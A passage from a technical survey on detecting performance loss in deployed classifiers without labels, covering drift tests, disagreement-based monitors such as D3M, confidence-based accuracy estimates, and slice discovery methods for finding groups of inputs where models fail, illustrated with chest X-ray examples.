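The change in patients is the same in every row. An operator with many patients and a fixed 5% threshold would therefore get an alarm for this shift every time, while a small clinic might miss a shift that lowers its model's accuracy by several points.

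One remedy is to raise an alarm only when the change is large enough, for example when D is at least 0.1. This stops alarms from becoming more frequent as the dataset grows, but a small change in the inputs can still do more harm than a large one. Inverting the colours of an X-ray changes every pixel, for example, yet a classifier may or may not still classify the image correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a check that needs a few labels. The operator trains a domain classifier to distinguish reference inputs from current ones. If it does better than chance on held-out inputs, the two sets differ. An expert then labels the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as current, and the operator checks how many of them the original model got right.

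Labelling only the most unusual inputs shows how much the shift hurts accuracy where it is strongest, which can differ greatly from its effect on the whole batch. If a model is 60% accurate on the 5% of X-rays that come from a new scanner and 92% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 90.4%, but an expert who labelled only the most unusual images would measure an accuracy close to 60%.

Another approach is to test how the model uses its inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares feature attributions, which are numbers that split a prediction into contributions from each feature. A feature that the model ignores contributes nothing, so a change in that feature alone doesn't raise an alarm. The thesis reports that comparing attributions is a more sensitive way to detect changes in model behaviour than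 comparing inputs. But such changes can be appropriate, since a good model should predict pneumonia more often when more patients have it.

### Disagreement among plausible models

Training data rarely determine a single model. Many models may fit the X-rays from the first hospital equally well. They mostly give the same answers on similar X-rays but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, because the training data don't determine the answers there. A monitor can measure this disagreement without labels. The disagreement should stay low if the inputs change in a way that all the plausible models handle alike, and rise if the change makes the model's answers doubtful.

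Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for such disagreement directly. It fine-tunes copies of the model to give the same answers as the original on the training data but different answers on as many of the new inputs as possible. It raises an alarm if the copies disagree with the original more often on the new inputs than on held-out normal ones. The operator therefore has to store the training data, which for a hospital may mean patient records, and fine-tune new copies for every test.

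Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring) to avoid both. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a classifier with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a mean and a variance for each logit instead of a single value. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability over this range of logits.
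2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws a batch of, say, 50 held-out normal inputs. For each input, D3M draws one set of logits at random, applies softmax and picks a class at random according to the resulting probabilities. This gives an alternative set of 50 answers. D3M makes 5,000 such sets and records the largest share of answers on which any of them differs from the model. It repeats this for 1,000 batches and stores the 1,000 maximums.
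3. **Deploy.** D3M does the same calculation for 50 new inputs. It raises an alarm if the new maximum is higher than 90% of the stored ones, which sets the false alarm rate on normal inputs at about 10%.

Suppose the stored maximums are sorted in ascending order and the 900th is 24%. A new batch triggers an alarm if one alternative set differs from the model on 15 of its 50 inputs, or 30%.

D3M picks classes at random because logits drawn from the last layer alone would mostly give the same answer as the model. When the model gives its top class a 70% probability, the input counts as a disagreement about 30% of the time. The statistic therefore rises when the model becomes less confident, but a batch of confident mistakes might not raise it.

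Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three benchmarks where models are known to lose accuracy. The first uses heart disease records, with training data from Cleveland and Hungary and new data from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second is CIFAR-10.1, 2,000 photographs collected to closely resemble CIFAR-10. The third is Camelyon17, images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 10 and 50 inputs. The output test is the one described above, and the deep ensemble compares the uncertainty of several independently trained networks.

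| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Domain classifier | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% / 64% | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

All the tests used a 10% significance level, so the output test and the domain classifier barely detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1. Its photographs look much like the originals but are somewhat harder to classify, and measuring disagreement detects this better than comparing distributions. D3M did about as well as Detectron without needing the training data. With batches of 200, it detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three benchmarks.

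These results probably overstate what an operator would get. D3M's detection rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease records in batches of 50. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which the false alarm rate on fresh normal data stayed below 10%, a filter an operator could also apply before deployment. But they also chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate on the deteriorating data, which an operator wouldn't have before the shift happened.

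All three benchmarks involve lost accuracy, so they can't show whether D3M avoids flagging harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on older records and tested it on later half-years, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. Performance dropped clearly when they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, and every method detected the change. The evidence that D3M can tell harmless shifts from harmful ones in practice comes mainly from this one dataset.

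An idealised version of D3M with two classes also has a mathematical guarantee. Given enough training data, its false alarm rate under harmless shifts stays close to the chosen level, and with enough new inputs it detects harmful shifts. However, a shift counts as "harmful" here if some plausible model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before, which is a sign of doubt but not necessarily of error. With a very flexible type of model, most shifts meet that definition.

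The guarantee also fails if the plausible models already disagree so much on normal inputs that their maximum disagreement is no higher on the new inputs. The detection rate is then no higher than roughly the false alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects. This is less likely with a more accurate model because fewer alternative models match its accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

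An operator can't tell from an alarm whether accuracy has fallen by one point or by thirty. Networks are often overconfident, so a model's average confidence can overstate its accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022), corrects for this with labelled normal data.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out X-rays right, an error rate of 10%. The operator sets a confidence threshold so that 10% of those X-rays fall below it. If that threshold is 0.72 and 18% of a new batch falls below it, the estimated accuracy on that batch is 82%.

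The classifier may be right on some X-rays below the threshold and wrong on some above it. Among the 1,000 held-out X-rays, 60 of the 100 below the threshold might be wrong, with the other 40 errors above it. The estimate is still right because the 40 correct answers below the threshold offset the 40 errors above it. ATC assumes that these two counts are also equal in the new batch. If the new batch of 1,000 has 90 correct answers below the threshold and 150 errors above it, the true accuracy is 76%, six points lower than the estimate of 82%.

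Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of shifts. The assumption is most doubtful when a shift causes the model to make wrong predictions with high confidence. For example, the X-ray classifier that relies on chest tubes might predict with very high confidence that a patient with an untreated collapsed lung doesn't have one.

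### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Operators can also estimate accuracy from a pattern across many models. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on ordinary test data against their accuracy on shifted data, rescaling both axes to stretch out the values near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line on these axes. An operator who knows the line for a shift can use it to predict a model's accuracy under that shift from its accuracy on ordinary test data, but fitting the line requires labels from the new setting.

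In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Whenever the networks' accuracy on new data was linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, their agreement on the two datasets was too, with almost the same slope and intercept. An operator can therefore estimate the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

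Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of X-rays at the first hospital and 80% at the second, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. Without the rescaling, each point of difference at the first hospital corresponds to 1.5 points at the second. A network that is 86% accurate at the first hospital is 4 points below the first pair's agreement rate, so its predicted accuracy at the second is 80 − 1.5 × 4 = 74%. A real estimate would use many more pairs, so the operator would have to train several networks.

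The linear relationship doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations on Camelyon17 and for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. Baek and colleagues observed agreement-on-the-line only in neural networks, so it may not help operators who use other types of models.

The line is also likely to break when a shift removes a shortcut, because the model that does better on the original test set can then do worse on the new data. The model described earlier, which relies on chest tubes, detected 84% of the collapsed lungs in its test set but only 40% of those without a tube. A hypothetical second model that relies on the lung itself might detect 80% of the cases with a tube and 75% of those without, or 79% of the same test set. In an emergency department where no patient has a tube yet, the second model would detect 75% of cases and the first only 40%.

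In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks rarely include such cases. They derive the conditions under which a shift properly tests whether a model relies on an unstable shortcut. Under those conditions, accuracy before the shift and accuracy under it should not be strongly and positively correlated. Most popular benchmarks show that correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that they are poor tests of reliance on shortcuts. Much of the evidence for the line therefore comes from relatively benign shifts. If an operator's networks had all learned to rely on the tube, they would agree with one another in the emergency department, and the operator might conclude that they were still accurate.

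### Two deployments that look the same

No improvement to these methods can make them reliable under every shift. For example, two hospitals might send the same 1,000 X-rays to the same model. At the first, 900 of the model's answers are correct. At the second, doctors have changed how they diagnose certain patchy shadows, so 150 of those 900 answers are now wrong. A label-free monitor receives the same inputs and outputs from both hospitals, so it must give both the same result. If it estimates 90% accuracy, it is 15 points too high at the second hospital, and even the best compromise, 82.5%, is 7.5 points off at both.

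Concept drift is the clearest example, but the argument can apply even if the link between images and diagnoses stays the same everywhere. If the new X-rays are unlike any in the training data, nobody has observed the correct diagnoses for them, and several labelling rules may fit everything known so far. Garg and colleagues proved that, in general, identifying a model's accuracy on new data is as hard as identifying the best possible model for those data.

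Accuracy can be estimated without labels if we make an assumption about how the data has changed. Suppose a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. At a new hospital it flags 24% of all patients. If only the share of patients with pneumonia has changed, that share must be 20%, since 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%. The accuracy is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.9 × 80% = 88%. But a new scanner could also produce the same 24%, and the predicted classes alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If 5% of patients have pneumonia and the model still detects 80% of them, it must be wrongly flagging about 21% of the others, and its accuracy is 79%.

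| Method | What it needs to assume about the new data |
|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Nothing to detect a change, but a link between such changes and lost accuracy to conclude more |
| Correction for label shift | Each disease looks the same as before, and only the frequencies have changed |
| Detectron, D3M | The right answer for a given input has not changed, and plausible models disagree where the deployed one fails |
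| ATC | Errors above the threshold still balance correct answers below it |
| Accuracy on the line | The line from other models' labelled results also holds for this model |
| Agreement on the line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line under this shift |

### What a small labelled sample adds

A few labels can separate the two hospitals. Suppose the operator picks 200 of the new X-rays at random, and an expert finds that the model got 152 of them right, or 76%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

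0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200) = 0.76 ± 0.059

The accuracy is therefore probably between 70% and 82%, which rules out the earlier 90%. This method works for any kind of shift, including concept drift, as long as the sample is random and the expert's labels follow the current rule. But narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 1,750 labels.

Label-free estimates can reduce the number of labels needed without adding an assumption. Suppose ATC estimates that a model is 82% accurate on a batch of 10,000 X-rays, 200 of which are labelled. ATC counts the model as correct on 166 of the labelled X-rays, but the model is wrong on 20 of those and correct on six of the others. ATC's estimate is therefore too high by 14 in 200, or 7 points, and the corrected estimate for the batch is 75%. The interval is about 5.0 points on either side, compared with 5.9 from the labels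 alone. Labelling another 80 X-rays would give about the same improvement. If ATC had been useless on these data, the correction would still have removed its bias, but the interval might have been wider than from the labels alone.

A random sample is less useful for rare classes. If 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, a sample of 200 X-rays would include about two or three cases, too few to estimate how many the model misses. Having experts label more of the X-rays that the model flags wouldn't reveal the missed cases, because they are among the X-rays it doesn't flag.

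Labels can also arrive late. Mougan Navarro distinguishes monitoring before a system delivers its predictions, when there are no labels, from monitoring afterwards, when labels often become available. A prediction of death within 14 days takes up to two weeks to check. The prediction may also change the outcome. If doctors respond to a warning and the patient survives, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records even if it was right.

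### What operators monitor in practice

Most monitoring relies on the simpler methods. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that operators use drift in inputs and predictions as a stand-in for performance because correct answers are often unavailable. It also found that tools for monitoring drift and performance were more mature than those for fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

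The newer review of 94 sources by Naveed and colleagues (2026) had similar findings. Input drift and prediction drift were among the most frequently monitored properties, along with safety and operational measures such as response time. Fixed thresholds, rules and measures of the distance between distributions were among the most common ways to detect a problem. Only two sources monitored concept drift by name, but this somewhat understates the coverage, because many sources monitored predictive performance, and comparing predictions with correct answers also reveals concept drift.

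Fifteen of the 94 sources described missing labels as a problem, and eight offered a way to deal with it, usually by measuring a substitute for accuracy. The open problems listed by Naveed and colleagues include how reliable these substitutes are, how to separate real drift from seasonal variation and noise, and how to control tests that are too sensitive at the scale of a live system. Fifteen sources also described badly chosen thresholds, which can produce so many alarms that engineers start ignoring them.

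Software usually handles detection and alerts, while people choose what to measure and investigate what went wrong. The most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, was finding the cause of a problem in a system with many connected parts. A drift alarm can come from a new scanner, a changed patient population or a fault in the program that prepares the images, and each needs a different fix.

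There is little evidence on how well these methods work in live systems. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. Many of the sources are product websites, which describe what a tool can do, and the tool's makers have little reason to publish the failures it misses.

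## Finding groups of inputs on which a classifier keeps failing

Drift tests and accuracy estimates describe a whole batch of inputs, but to repair a model, a developer also needs to know what its wrong answers have in common. Slice discovery automatically searches for groups of similar inputs on which the model often fails. It starts from the model's errors, so it needs inputs with known correct answers, which transcripts of language models usually lack. Developers normally run it on held-out data, because a network makes few mistakes on its own training examples.

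### What the search looks for

Let ℓ be 1 for an input that the model gets wrong and 0 for one that it gets right. A slicing function g gives 1 for inputs inside the slice and 0 for all others. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require that

average of ℓ where g = 1 > average of ℓ over all inputs + ε

The developer chooses the margin ε. If the model's overall error rate is 10% and ε is 5 percentage points, a slice counts as failing only if its error rate is above 15%.

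This condition is too easy to meet on its own. The set of all errors has an error rate of 100%, but the developer learns nothing new from it. A slice must therefore also be coherent, meaning that its members share a property that a person can describe.

Yu and colleagues turn coherence into a number. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and count the links inside the slice. Their algorithm, MCSD, gives every image a weight w between 0 and 1, up to a fixed total, and maximises

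sum of w_i × ℓ_i + λ × sum of w_i × w_j × q_ij

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on image i, and q_ij is 1 if image j is one of the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first sum is larger when the selected images have high losses, the second is larger when they are similar to each other, and λ sets the balance. Yu and colleagues tested this on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces, with a network that predicts whether a person is blond. The network was 98.2% accurate on people who are not blond, but 75.7% on the slice that MCSD found. The example images from that slice show women in old-fashioned photographs, a pattern not covered by any of CelebA's 40 labelled attributes.

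The comparison group also matters. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares only inputs that have the same correct answer. Suppose a model misses many cases of pneumonia on every scanner, and a hospital uses portable scanners mostly for very ill patients, who are more likely to have pneumonia. X-rays from portable scanners would then have a high error rate even if the scanner made no difference. Comparing pneumonia cases from portable scanners with other pneumonia cases avoids wrongly attributing these errors to the scanner.

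### Searching the columns of a table

If each input has recorded attributes, such as age group, ward and scanner type, a program can search combinations of them. Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with slices defined by one condition, such as "over 80". It compares the average loss inside each slice with the average loss outside, divides the difference by the typical spread of the losses, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is large and significant, Slice Finder reports the slice. Otherwise it adds another condition, such as "over 80 and portable scanner", and tests again.

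SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm introduced in 2021, ranks slices by a score that weighs the error rate against the size:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of inputs / size of slice − 1)

Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on 10,000 X-rays, and α is 0.95. A slice of 500 X-rays with a 30% error rate scores 1.9 − 0.95 = 0.95. A slice of 50 X-rays with a 50% error rate scores 3.8 − 9.95 = −6.15, because the slice is so small.

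The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 attributes of four values each, there are 72,960 slices with three conditions. SliceLine avoids checking most of them. Adding a condition to a slice can't add inputs or errors, so it can calculate the best score any narrower slice could reach and skip all the narrower slices if that score is too low.

The conditions that define each slice found this way also describe it, but the search can only find patterns in attributes that somebody recorded. A hospital's database may list the patient's age and the scanner, but not whether a chest tube is visible in the image.

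### Clustering errors and then naming the clusters

For images without such a table, researchers first used embeddings. Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues introduced in 2022, places a soft-edged sphere in the network's embedding space, so that images near the centre count more than distant ones. It moves and resizes the sphere to find the highest average loss. A minimum total weight prevents the sphere from shrinking onto a single bad mistake. Spotlight gives no description, so a person has to look at the images and work out what they share.

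Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues also introduced in 2022, adds a description. It uses embeddings from CLIP, the network that represents images and text in the same space, and works as follows:

1. It fits a set of overlapping clusters to the images. A cluster j contributes to the likelihood of an image with embedding u, correct label y and predicted label ŷ by

 P(j) × P(u | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

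A larger γ makes the members of a cluster more alike in the kind of error and less alike in appearance. To describe a cluster, the method averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. For a cluster of collapsed lungs, this removes what all collapsed lungs share. The method then compares the remainder with the embeddings of many prepared sentences and picks the closest sentence as the description.

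The groups found depend on which properties the embedding separates. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) argues that CLIP's embeddings mix many properties together, so the inputs in a cluster may share no single property that matters for the task. It also cites nonsensical automatic descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

### Tagging images and then searching the tags

HiBug2 goes back to searching a table, but uses a vision-language model to fill in the columns:

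1. **Choose attributes.** The model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. It compares pairs of images from the dataset to find differences, and it lists properties that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart.
2. **Choose tags.** Each attribute gets a fixed list of values, such as "sitting" and "standing" for pose.
3. **Tag every image.** One query takes about six seconds per image, so 10,000 images take about half an hour with 50 queries running in parallel.
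4. **Search combinations.** The program starts with single tags and adds one attribute at a time, dropping any slice with fewer than ten images. It can't drop slices for high accuracy in the same way, because a narrower slice may have a lower accuracy than the broader one.
5. **Remove unnecessary conditions.** If a narrower slice has a higher accuracy than the broader one, the program discards it.

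Chen and colleagues tested this on photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They found 1,086 slices with up to three tags on which a small network's accuracy was more than 20 points below its average, compared with 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another public model. The small network confused white teddy bears with polar bears. BLIP tended to label black bears as sloth bears when the photograph included a man-made object, such as a zoo fence.

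Many of the small network's 1,086 slices overlap, so they are not all separate faults. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 20 new photographs of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on overlapping slices, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the remaining data. Repairing one slice can therefore reduce accuracy elsewhere.

The tags can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues reply that a few wrong tags barely change a slice's average accuracy, which is true of large slices. In a slice of ten images, however, each wrongly tagged image can change the accuracy by up to 10 points. The tagging errors may also not be random, since the tagger could fail on the same dark or blurred images as the classifier.

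### Using the classifier's own concepts

A separate tagger describes what is in an image, which may differ from what the classifier used to classify it. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts whether each concept on a list, such as "black bill" or "lake", is present, then predicts the class from those predictions alone.

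CB-SLICE takes only the images that this model misclassifies and processes them in three steps:

1. For each concept, it calculates how much the class probabilities would change if the concept were absent or present. It weights the two changes by c, the predicted probability of the concept:

 T = (1 − c) × change if absent + c × change if present

If c is 0.8 and the changes are 1.5 and 0.05, T is 0.34. CB-SLICE keeps the ten concepts with the highest average T for each class.
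2. It clusters the misclassified images by the logits of these concepts. The training loss favors clusters whose images share both the concepts actually present and the concepts the model predicted.
3. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

Comparing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones shows which part of the model went wrong. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits. In one group of inputs, it misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised two 1s but gave the wrong sum, because most such pairs in the training data were red and these were not. A developer could fix the first error by adding more varied images of the digit 3 to the training data, and the second by adding more pairs of 1s that aren't red.

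CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models and requires labels for every concept. Training a concept bottleneck model just to diagnose an ordinary network can be misleading, because the two may fail on different images. In an experiment with cats and dogs, an ordinary network correctly classified 68% of cats photographed outdoors, while one of the concept bottleneck models correctly classified 38%.

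### Missed objects and false alarms

An object detector can find nine pedestrians in an image and miss the tenth, so marking the whole image as right or wrong hides which detection failed. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore clusters individual mistakes. It represents each missed object or false alarm with two embeddings, one of its box and one of a region twice as large. In one example, a car detector drew a box around three barrels, and the larger region showed that they were in the sidecar of a motorcycle. Language models then describe each cluster.

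Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start from descriptions instead. A language model proposes situations in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", drawing some from general knowledge and others from captions of the actual images. A vision-language model then judges whether each description fits each object, and a softmax over its "yes" and "no" logits gives a score between 0 and 1.

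GH-ESD accepts a description only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. This could remove descriptions that merely sound plausible. Very distant cars, for example, showed no consistent trend.

Whole sentences can express relations that separate tags can't. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't identify what is in front of the bicycle, and no simple tag describes a dumpster that looks like a truck. On a set of 21 failure patterns defined by experts, GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions. Of these, 74% matched one of the patterns, and together they covered 90% of the patterns. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched a pattern, and together they covered 71% of the patterns. A language model judged the matches, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

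### Scores on planted failures

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failure patterns, so researchers often create some on purpose. They train a classifier on data with a built-in flaw and check whether a method finds the group that the flaw affects. There are three common ways to do this:

- **A false clue.** In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A network trained on them often fails when the background doesn't match.
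- **A rare group.** The researchers remove most training examples of one group.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers change some of the training labels in one group.

The usual measure is Precision@10. For each planted group, researchers look at the ten most typical members of every discovered slice and record the largest share that belongs to the group. Precision@10 is the average of these shares over all planted groups. For example, if there are two planted groups, and the best slices for them have nine and six images from the matching group among their ten, Precision@10 is 0.75.

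Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four datasets. The table shows results for four of these six methods on concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together. MetaShift contains the cats and dogs, and MNIST-Sum contains the pairs of digits.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
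| Domino | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2 the true concept labels instead of using its tagger, so its low scores reflect only its search and can't be due to wrong tags.

CB-SLICE also has an advantage in this comparison because it searches only misclassified images. On Waterbirds, the two planted groups make up about 5% of all images but almost half of the errors. Ten images picked at random from the errors would score about 0.24, compared with 0.03 for ten picked from the whole dataset. Restricting the search to errors doesn't by itself explain a score of 0.83, but any method could do the same. When Liu, Bhatia and Fetit restricted their own clustering to errors in one preliminary run, precision more than doubled for most types of input.

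Precision@10 also doesn't penalize extra slices. A method that returns thousands of useless slices along with two good ones can get a perfect score, and returning more slices gives it more chances of a good match.

Yu and colleagues used a larger benchmark, dcbench, with 886 combinations of a trained network and a known weak group.

| Method | False clue | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
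| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Plumb and colleagues (2023) introduced PlaneSpot, which clusters images after reducing their embeddings to two dimensions. They also built one of the earlier tests of these methods, generating artificial images to control how many blind spots a classifier had and what defined them. Both factors affected the results, and PlaneSpot often beat the existing methods. On dcbench, however, it came last on all three kinds of failure, so a good result on one set of planted failures may not carry over to another.

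A method's scores can differ even on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the classifier. This may be partly because Konforti and colleagues rebuilt the test data to resemble the training data, leaving only 44 waterbirds on land among 3,696 images. In the official test set, each kind of bird appears about equally often on both backgrounds.

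### Why natural failures may be harder to find

A planted failure usually involves one simple property, and the benchmark's inputs to the methods often include a word for that property. For example, Konforti and colleagues' concept lists include the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. A developer who doesn't know the failure pattern may leave the concept that describes it off the list.

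Liu, Bhatia and Fetit showed with chest X-rays how much the choice of data to search matters. They trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using very few side-view X-rays of enlarged hearts. A search using only the images had a Precision@10 of 0.621, while one using only the scanner's records reached 0.909 because the records state the direction of the view.

Planted failures can also be unusually severe. In MNIST-Sum, the concept bottleneck models misclassified every image in the two planted groups but correctly classified at least 93% of the images in every other group. Almost any sensible search should have a good chance of finding the planted groups when the difference in accuracy is this large.

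Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from natural failures instead. They ran four object detectors on about 12,000 images, and three researchers defined 21 failure patterns from the detectors' mistakes. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours labelling these mistakes and those for a similar set of patterns in image segmentation. FACTS, an embedding method, had scored 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, but it scored 0.28 on this benchmark. HiBug2 scored 0.63 and GH-ESD 0.73. FACTS was at a disadvantage because it was designed for whole images, so its drop isn't entirely due to natural failures being harder.

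This benchmark is still easier than a real search in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 21 patterns with the correct answer. This removed all the one-off mistakes a developer would normally have to sort through.

Benchmarks can also penalize a method for finding a real failure. If "blond men" is the only failure planted in a CelebA benchmark, a slice of old-fashioned photographs counts as a miss, even if the network does fail on them.

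### Slices that appear by chance

Searching many slices will turn up some that look bad only by luck. Suppose a program examines 500 slices of 100 X-rays each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every slice. Each slice has about a 1% chance of containing 18 or more errors, so about five of the 500 will contain that many, although the model has no particular weakness there. A developer who looks at one of these slices may well find something the images have in common, since any 100 images selected by age and scanner will share something.

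Small slices make this worse. Suppose a model is 78% accurate, as the bear classifier was before its repair. A slice of ten images with no special weakness has about a 5% chance of scoring more than 20 points lower, so a program that checked 10,000 such slices would flag about 480 of them by chance. The slice counts for HiBug2 used the same 20-point margin and a minimum of ten images, so they probably include some false patterns, although larger slices are much less likely to be flagged by chance.

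One solution is a stricter threshold. With 500 slices, the Bonferroni correction described earlier requires 24 errors in 100 instead of 18. This nearly eliminates false patterns, but a slice with a true error rate of 25% would reach that threshold only about 63% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is less strict because it limits the expected share of false patterns among those reported. They found GH-ESD's results stayed stable with it.

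The developer can instead confirm each pattern on fresh data. She keeps the threshold of 18 errors for the search, then collects 100 new labelled X-rays for every slice that passed. Each of the five false slices again has a 1% chance of reaching 18 errors, so the expected number that pass both rounds is 0.05. A slice with a true error rate of 25% passes each round about 96% of the time, and both rounds about 93% of the time. This method catches more real patterns than the strict threshold does, but it requires new labels.

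The fresh data also give a better estimate of how serious the problem is. The search selects slices with high observed error rates, so on average those rates are higher than the true ones, even for slices with a real problem. If a slice with a true error rate of 15% happened to show 20% in the search, the new sample would probably show something closer to 15%.

The developer has to settle the definition of the slice before looking at the new errors. This is easy for a slice defined by tags or columns. It is harder for a cluster from Domino, because the cluster's definition includes the predicted and correct labels. If the developer used those labels to assign new images, the cluster would again collect mistakes, and the failure pattern would seem to be confirmed. The developer should assign new images by their embeddings alone. CB-SLICE has a similar problem, since a slice built only from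 errors always has an error rate of 100%. To find the real rate, the developer must also count the correctly classified images that fit the slice's description. On Waterbirds, for instance, the models classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly.

A sample from the same source confirms that the pattern exists there, but not that it will recur after release.

### From a slice to a hypothesis

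Even a real slice is useful only if someone can work out what its inputs have in common. Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 people, who looked at 40 slices from two algorithms and wrote down where they thought an object detector was failing. The slices helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants had difficulty forming hypotheses from them. Chen and colleagues, discussing this study, note that different people can describe the same group of images in very different ways.

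Suppose a slice contains 20 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest tube, and 15 of the patients are women. One person may conclude that the model fails on women and another that it relies on the tube. To choose between these explanations, the developer can compare error rates for women with a tube and men without one.

Later tools address part of this problem. HiBug2 gives each slice a definition, so users don't have to guess which property its images share. VISLIX lets users check their own hypotheses by typing a description. It then creates the matching slice and calculates how well the detector performs on it. Yan and colleagues designed VISLIX this way partly because Johnson and colleagues had criticised methods that run once and can't respond to the user.

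A clear description can still be wrong about the cause, and recent evaluations provide little evidence on this. Konforti and colleagues compared explanations by showing examples, and Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether descriptions matched the experts' descriptions. Neither test measures whether a reader would choose the right repair based on the description.

### From a hypothesis to a repair

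A medical experiment by Liu, Bhatia and Fetit shows how a true description of a failure can suggest the wrong repair. They trained a classifier to detect whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. To create a failure deliberately, they relabelled 30% of the abnormal front-view X-rays in the training data as normal.

They then searched for slices with a version of Domino that can also use the text of radiologists' reports and the scanner's records. To describe a slice, the program compared the reports of misclassified X-rays with those of correctly classified ones from the same class, and listed the words more typical of the errors. The word "portable" came up consistently.

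The word is a useful clue to the failures, but not their cause. Portable scanners take X-rays from the front, so the word separates frontal views from side views. A hospital that took it literally might suspect poor image quality and collect more X-rays from portable scanners. If the new X-rays had the same kind of wrong labels, the classifier would keep failing, so the right fix is to correct the labels. A radiologist could check whether image quality or labeling was the problem by rereading a sample of the training X-rays, since about 30% of the abnormal frontal ones are labeled wrong.

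Liu, Bhatia and Fetit did not test a repair, and they knew the cause only because they had planted it. The slices were also not very pure. With images alone, Precision@10 was 0.667, about the same as the 0.672 they got by pooling all the errors without any search. The search still helped with the description, because without it the only distinctive word was "normal".

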